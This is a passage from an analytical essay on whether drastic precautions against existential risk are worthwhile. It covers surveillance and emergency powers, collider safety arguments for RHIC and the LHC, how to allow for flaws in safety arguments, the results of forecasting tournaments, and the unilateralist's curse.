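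*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further, arguing that a global surveillance state would itself be an existential risk. States have carried out many of history's worst massacres. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. A world government would want to stay in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent and block any invention that might create rivals. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself.

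The essay's alternative is faster technological progress, assuming that every black ball has an antidote. If people draw many balls at once, an antidote is less likely to arrive too late. The benefit is small unless they draw a large share of the urn at once. With a hundred balls drawn ten at a time, the chance that a particular antidote arrives no later than its black ball rises only from 50% to about 55%. And some technologies may have no affordable antidote, in which case faster progress only makes the disaster happen sooner.

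Response risk is a good reason to count the harm that precautions do, but it doesn't show that doing nothing is safer. The bans that Cremer and Kemp prefer also need enforcement. They cite a 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed further research. States can give up a military programme of doubtful value without monitoring people's homes, but enforcing a ban on a bomb made from glass and a battery would require surveillance much closer to the Panopticon.

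Democratic approval is also weakest as a safeguard when people are most afraid. The US Senate passed the Patriot Act, which gave the government wide new powers against terrorism, by 98 votes to 1. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If one person in a million worldwide were a plotter, catching them all at that ratio would mean jailing 820,000 innocent people.

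### What happened to earlier emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp give several examples of emergency powers that grew or lasted. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they see it as the broad basis of the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. But only some of the powers behind that surveillance have lasted. After Snowden's disclosures, Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, and the part of the act that had been used to justify it lapsed in 2020. PRISM, which collected data from internet companies, relied mainly on a separate 2008 law that Congress renewed in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

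Other cases are mixed. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and abolished them in 1952, seven years after the war ended. Cremer and Kemp report that governments used emergency powers more in 2020 than ever before. Most governments had lifted their main COVID-19 restrictions within about three years. We can't estimate from examples like these what share of emergency powers outlive their purpose, because people are more likely to remember the ones that did.

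The closest precedent for a response to an existential threat is the response to the threat of nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp point out that the danger of sudden war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to surround the weapons with unprecedented secrecy. The president still has that power, long after the Cold War. This shows that a danger with no end date can produce powers that last indefinitely, but not that emergency powers outlast the danger, since the weapons still exist.

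Their most serious examples are the fall of the Roman Republic and of Weimar Germany, where emergency powers helped to destroy the political system they were supposed to protect. Nazi rule lasted twelve years and ended only when other states defeated it, but a world government would have no other states to defeat it. Roman emperors ruled for about 1,500 years, counting the eastern empire, but that is less than a tenth of the 20,000 years it would take for a 5% loss to cancel the example measure's gain. History therefore gives good reason to expect some emergency powers to last for decades but little reason to expect any to last forever, so the case for permanence depends almost entirely on new technology.

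Governments can design measures so that they are less likely to become permanent. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* suggests that major treaties should include reauthorisation clauses, so that they lapse unless the parties renew them. Provisions of the Patriot Act lapsed this way in 2020, although such a clause is useless once a regime controls the people who vote on renewal. Narrow powers are also easier to reverse. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. This rule wouldn't stop someone from making a bomb out of a battery, but a later government could repeal it far more easily than it could dismantle a system that watched everyone, including its own opponents.

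## Whether such small probabilities can be known

A government can find out what the example measure costs and roughly how many people it kills, but not whether it lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million. That figure has to come from an argument, because even afterwards there is nothing to observe in 999,999 cases out of a million, when the decade goes the same way with or without the measure. Particle physicists have made the most careful arguments about risks this small, to show that their new machines wouldn't destroy the Earth.

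### What the survival of the Moon rules out

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek helped cause public alarm while trying to reassure people. He dismissed a worry about black holes but mentioned another danger, the strangelet, though he called such a disaster "not plausible". The laboratory's director soon asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report.

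A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks. One with a negative charge might absorb ordinary nuclei until it had converted the whole planet. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions for this to happen. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to produce one, and its charge would have to be negative. They think each condition is unlikely and rely mainly on these theoretical reasons.

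They also used evidence from the Moon. It has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei, have struck its surface directly for about five billion years. Iron nuclei have hit iron there about 10²⁸ times, and the Moon hasn't turned into strange matter. Most strangelets made in this way would be moving fast and would break up in the lunar soil, so the physicists reduced the number by a factor of a million, to 10²². RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which limits its chance of disaster to about

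2 × 10¹¹ / 10²² = 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

This assumes that iron collisions at relatively low energies are a fair test of gold collisions at RHIC energies. Collisions more like RHIC's are rarer in nature and give weaker limits.

| Collisions on the Moon taken as comparable | Highest chance of disaster in ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
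| Nuclei as heavy as gold on iron, lower energy | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold on iron, RHIC's energy | no limit | no limit |

The last row matches RHIC most closely, and in that case the Moon's survival rules out nothing. So even with billions of years of natural experiments, physicists needed theory to exclude a risk of one in a million. Nobody has a comparable record for AI or engineered pandemics.

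### Kent's criticism

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent complained that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. The Brookhaven reviewers had said in their first draft that limits as high as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase and wrote that they wouldn't try to decide what limit was acceptable.

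Three other physicists, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, used the rarity of supernovae to limit the probability of a disaster. Strangelets formed in space would end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. The physicists derived a limit of 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten years and concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year runs, so at 2 in 100 million each, the expected number of disasters would be one.

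Kent multiplied the same limit by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. De Rújula called this multiplication "absurd". Kent replied that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected toll is at least as bad. From British rules on radioactive waste, he derived a maximum acceptable probability of killing everyone of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, roughly a thousandth of the limit implied by the Canvey Island decision. Including the people who would live over the next billion years lowered his figure to 10⁻²².

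Some people involved in collider policy preferred an "asteroid test", which would allow any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent answered that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die naturally. He gave more weight to the objection that his ceiling ignores the benefits of research, but noted that the reviewers had called the risk negligible and hadn't argued that it was worth running.

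None of this shows that RHIC was dangerous. Kent stresses that these figures are upper limits and that the true risk may be zero. But the limits are less secure than they look. In a note added in 2015, he points out that the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving if the risk were exactly at the stated limit, so being 95% confident requires multiplying each limit by three.

### Evidence that only survivors can collect

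The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than the Moon's that such catastrophes are rare. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) explains that however often planets are destroyed, observers will always find themselves on one that hasn't been. People could have noticed a ruined Moon, but not vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, because it would spread at the speed of light and kill them as it arrived. The Brookhaven reviewers had put the chance of triggering it below 2 × 10⁻³⁶, partly because it had never happened.

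Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence without this bias. If such catastrophes were common, most civilisations would live on planets that formed earlier than the Earth did. They inferred from the Earth's late formation that such catastrophes happen at most about once per billion years, and from this that the risk from colliders is at most one in a trillion a year. Kent objected, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, that a planet's formation date is no evidence about dangers that can destroy it only after it forms. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank him for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay, which could also strike before a planet existed. Kent's other objection still applies. The step from natural disasters to colliders assumes that the dangerous collisions happen at least a thousand times as often in nature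 as in colliders, but the Brookhaven review supports a factor of only ten on cautious assumptions.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised the same questions at higher energies. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculates that cosmic rays have already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. White dwarfs and neutron stars, however, are dense enough to stop the fast ones too, and those stars still exist. The review found "no basis for any conceivable threat".

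### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

If a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance only if the report's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including the possibility that it isn't. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound,

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

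Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

For most arguments, one in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1% or 2% of drug doses wrong. The supernova argument for RHIC had about thirty steps, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give it about a 0.3% chance of failing. Experts leave things out even when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb,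 tested in 1954, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15 because they overlooked how one form of lithium would contribute. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the survivors' bias in its safety case.

The formula makes extremely small estimates almost useless on their own. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Kent had already written in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "far from negligible" when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe. With that chance of error, the 10⁻⁴⁰ adds almost nothing to the total probability.

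The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues calculate that, for the LHC, this chance would have to be below 0.15% if people would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths and the argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. In 2008, they saw no good reason to be confident that it was that low.

This seems too severe. A mistake in the safety case doesn't by itself make a disaster likely. The LHC would still have to be able to make black holes, which requires extra dimensions of space, and the black holes would have to be stable, lose their charge and grow quickly. If each of these four conditions had an independent 1-in-20 chance, the chance of all four would be 1 in 160,000. They aren't fully independent, but the link between stability and charge loss makes disaster even less likely. Ellis and colleagues explain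 that a black hole would lose its charge by a process much like the one that makes it evaporate, so a stable black hole would probably keep its charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped any stable, charged black holes made by cosmic rays, and both have survived.

Better evidence can reduce the problem. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, both fail only one time in a million, and the total risk in the example falls back to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend using separate arguments, repeating calculations, and having a "red team" try to show that the danger is real.

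### How well forecasters do

Estimates of extinction risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war rest largely on judgement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was designed to test whether argument could improve that judgement. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters worked through four stages over four months, with incentives to be accurate and to write reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

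The median forecasts for extinction by 2100, 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, barely moved. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that even the most active participants seldom changed their minds, and some later blamed hurried notes and slow replies. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common.

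We need to know how much the measure changes the risk, not the level of the risk, so the gap between the two medians overstates the problem. Converted to a single decade, that gap is about 0.66 percentage points, or 6,600 times the effect of the example measure. Suppose the measure removes a fixed share of the risk, and that this lowers the risk by one in a million on the experts' figure. On the superforecasters' figure, the reduction is about one in six million. In expectation, the measure then saves about 1,300 people now alive instead of 8,200, hardly more than the 1,000 it kills.

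Forecasters also disagree about which dangers matter most. The superforecasters thought extinction by nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction by an engineered pathogen, whereas Ord thought an existential catastrophe more than thirty times as likely to come from an engineered pandemic as from nuclear war. A government choosing between an arms treaty and a vaccine programme would get opposite advice from Ord and the superforecasters.

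The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the Institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, but said that very few researchers have studied forecasts of low probabilities.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared them with the forecasts. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks,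 superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

The experts' better forecasts on AI do not show that the more worried group has better judgement. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also covers green technology, where the experts did worse. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change.

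Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use it to decide whether to believe 6% or 1%. The Institute's 2026 survey doesn't help us decide either, because nobody can score its forecasts for 2100 yet.

Shulman and Thornley say that their estimates needn't be perfectly accurate, because it is often enough for a risk to exceed some low value. This is a fair defence of their package, which they expect to reduce risk by at least 0.1 percentage points and which breaks even at 0.06. It doesn't help the example measure much, because ordinary disagreement among forecasters is enough to eliminate most of that measure's gain.

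### When a measure might raise the risk

An error in an argument that a danger is tiny usually means that the danger is larger. An error in an argument that a measure helps may mean that it does nothing, or does harm. Suppose the example measure has a 90% chance of lowering extinction risk by one in a million, as its supporters claim, and a 10% chance of raising it by one in 100,000, because the broken treaty leads other states to hide dangerous research. The expected change in risk is

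(0.1 × 10⁻⁵) − (0.9 × 10⁻⁶) = +10⁻⁷.

The measure probably works, but on average it raises the risk by one in ten million.

Taken to an extreme, this worry could forbid everything. Ord and colleagues consider someone who fears that dropping a pencil might end the world. They answer that, since there is no plausible way for this to happen, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. The treaty is a harder case because we can describe specific ways that breaking it could help and others that could do harm, and we have no reason to expect them to balance. The strike on Osirak and the asteroid programme had the same problem.

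Known costs don't count for more just because they are known, at least for someone who maximises expected value. But they weigh more heavily once she has reduced an uncertain benefit to a realistic size. Governments tend to pick measures whose estimated benefits look large, and estimates that look large are more likely than others to be too high. If the true effects of such measures are spread evenly around zero with a typical size s, and estimates of them have a typical error e, the standard correction is to multiply the estimate by

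s² / (s² + e²).

When errors are three times as large as true effects, the expected effect is one tenth of the estimate. The example measure would then be expected to save 820 people now alive, fewer than it kills, and it would still cost $50 billion.

### The unilateralist's curse

Mistaken estimates do more damage when several governments can each act alone. Suppose nine governments are considering a strike on the same laboratory, and the strike would in fact do more harm than good. Each government studies the evidence separately and has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to attack. The chance that at least one of them attacks is

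1 − 0.84⁹ ≈ 79%.

The government most optimistic about the strike effectively makes the decision. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Shulman and Thornley cite that paper to make the same point about AI, where the developers who most underestimate the dangers are the most likely to release a system.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that each actor move its decision closer to what the group as a whole would decide. Governments could share their evidence, or hold a vote and accept the result. If each government still has a 16% chance of being wrong, a majority of the nine will wrongly support the strike less than 1% of the time. Governments that can't talk to each other can demand a larger estimated benefit before acting. A government that sees the other eight holding back should consider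 whether they know something it doesn't.

Other countries' restraint isn't always good evidence, though. They might decline to buy the example measure because most of its benefits would go to foreigners, not because they doubt it works. Voting also helps much less if all nine governments rely on the same mistaken intelligence.

Giving every government a veto creates the opposite problem. If a strike were worthwhile, and each permanent member of the Security Council had a 16% chance of wrongly opposing it, at least one would block it 58% of the time. A majority vote avoids giving the decision to the most optimistic or the most pessimistic government, but the great powers are unlikely to accept majority votes on war.

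### Ignorance and inaction

A government that does nothing is also relying on an estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the risk from AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to support their warnings. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to working with rough probabilities. Not knowing whether a measure would lower the risk by one in a million or one in ten million is no reason to treat its effect as zero.

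This is a good reply to anyone who would wait for proof, but it is stronger for some measures than for others. If a measure is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero but its cost is certain, so a government that knows no more than this should keep its $50 billion. The reply is stronger for better ventilation in a high-security laboratory, because ventilation is cheap and it is hard to imagine how it could make extinction more likely.

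A government can also delay the decision and study the question. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, the philosopher Christian Munthe (2019) warns that this has no natural end, because extinction would be so bad that one more study always seems worthwhile. Research into a single danger could then use up all available resources. Courts and drug regulators stop at a point set by their own rules, but Munthe thinks such rules are harder to defend when humanity itself is at stake. He insists that the downsides of delay, including the benefits people miss while they wait, must limit how much precaution we take.

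Those costs can be compared with the value of what a study might reveal. Suppose the example measure is equally likely to work as claimed or to raise the risk by the same amount, and a study could establish which. At $11.8 million for each person now alive, without discounting and leaving the treaty aside, a measure that works is worth about $35 billion more than it costs. The study would be worth up to half of that, or about $17 billion. If the study took a year and the delay lost a tenth of the measure's benefit, it would still be worth about $13 billion.
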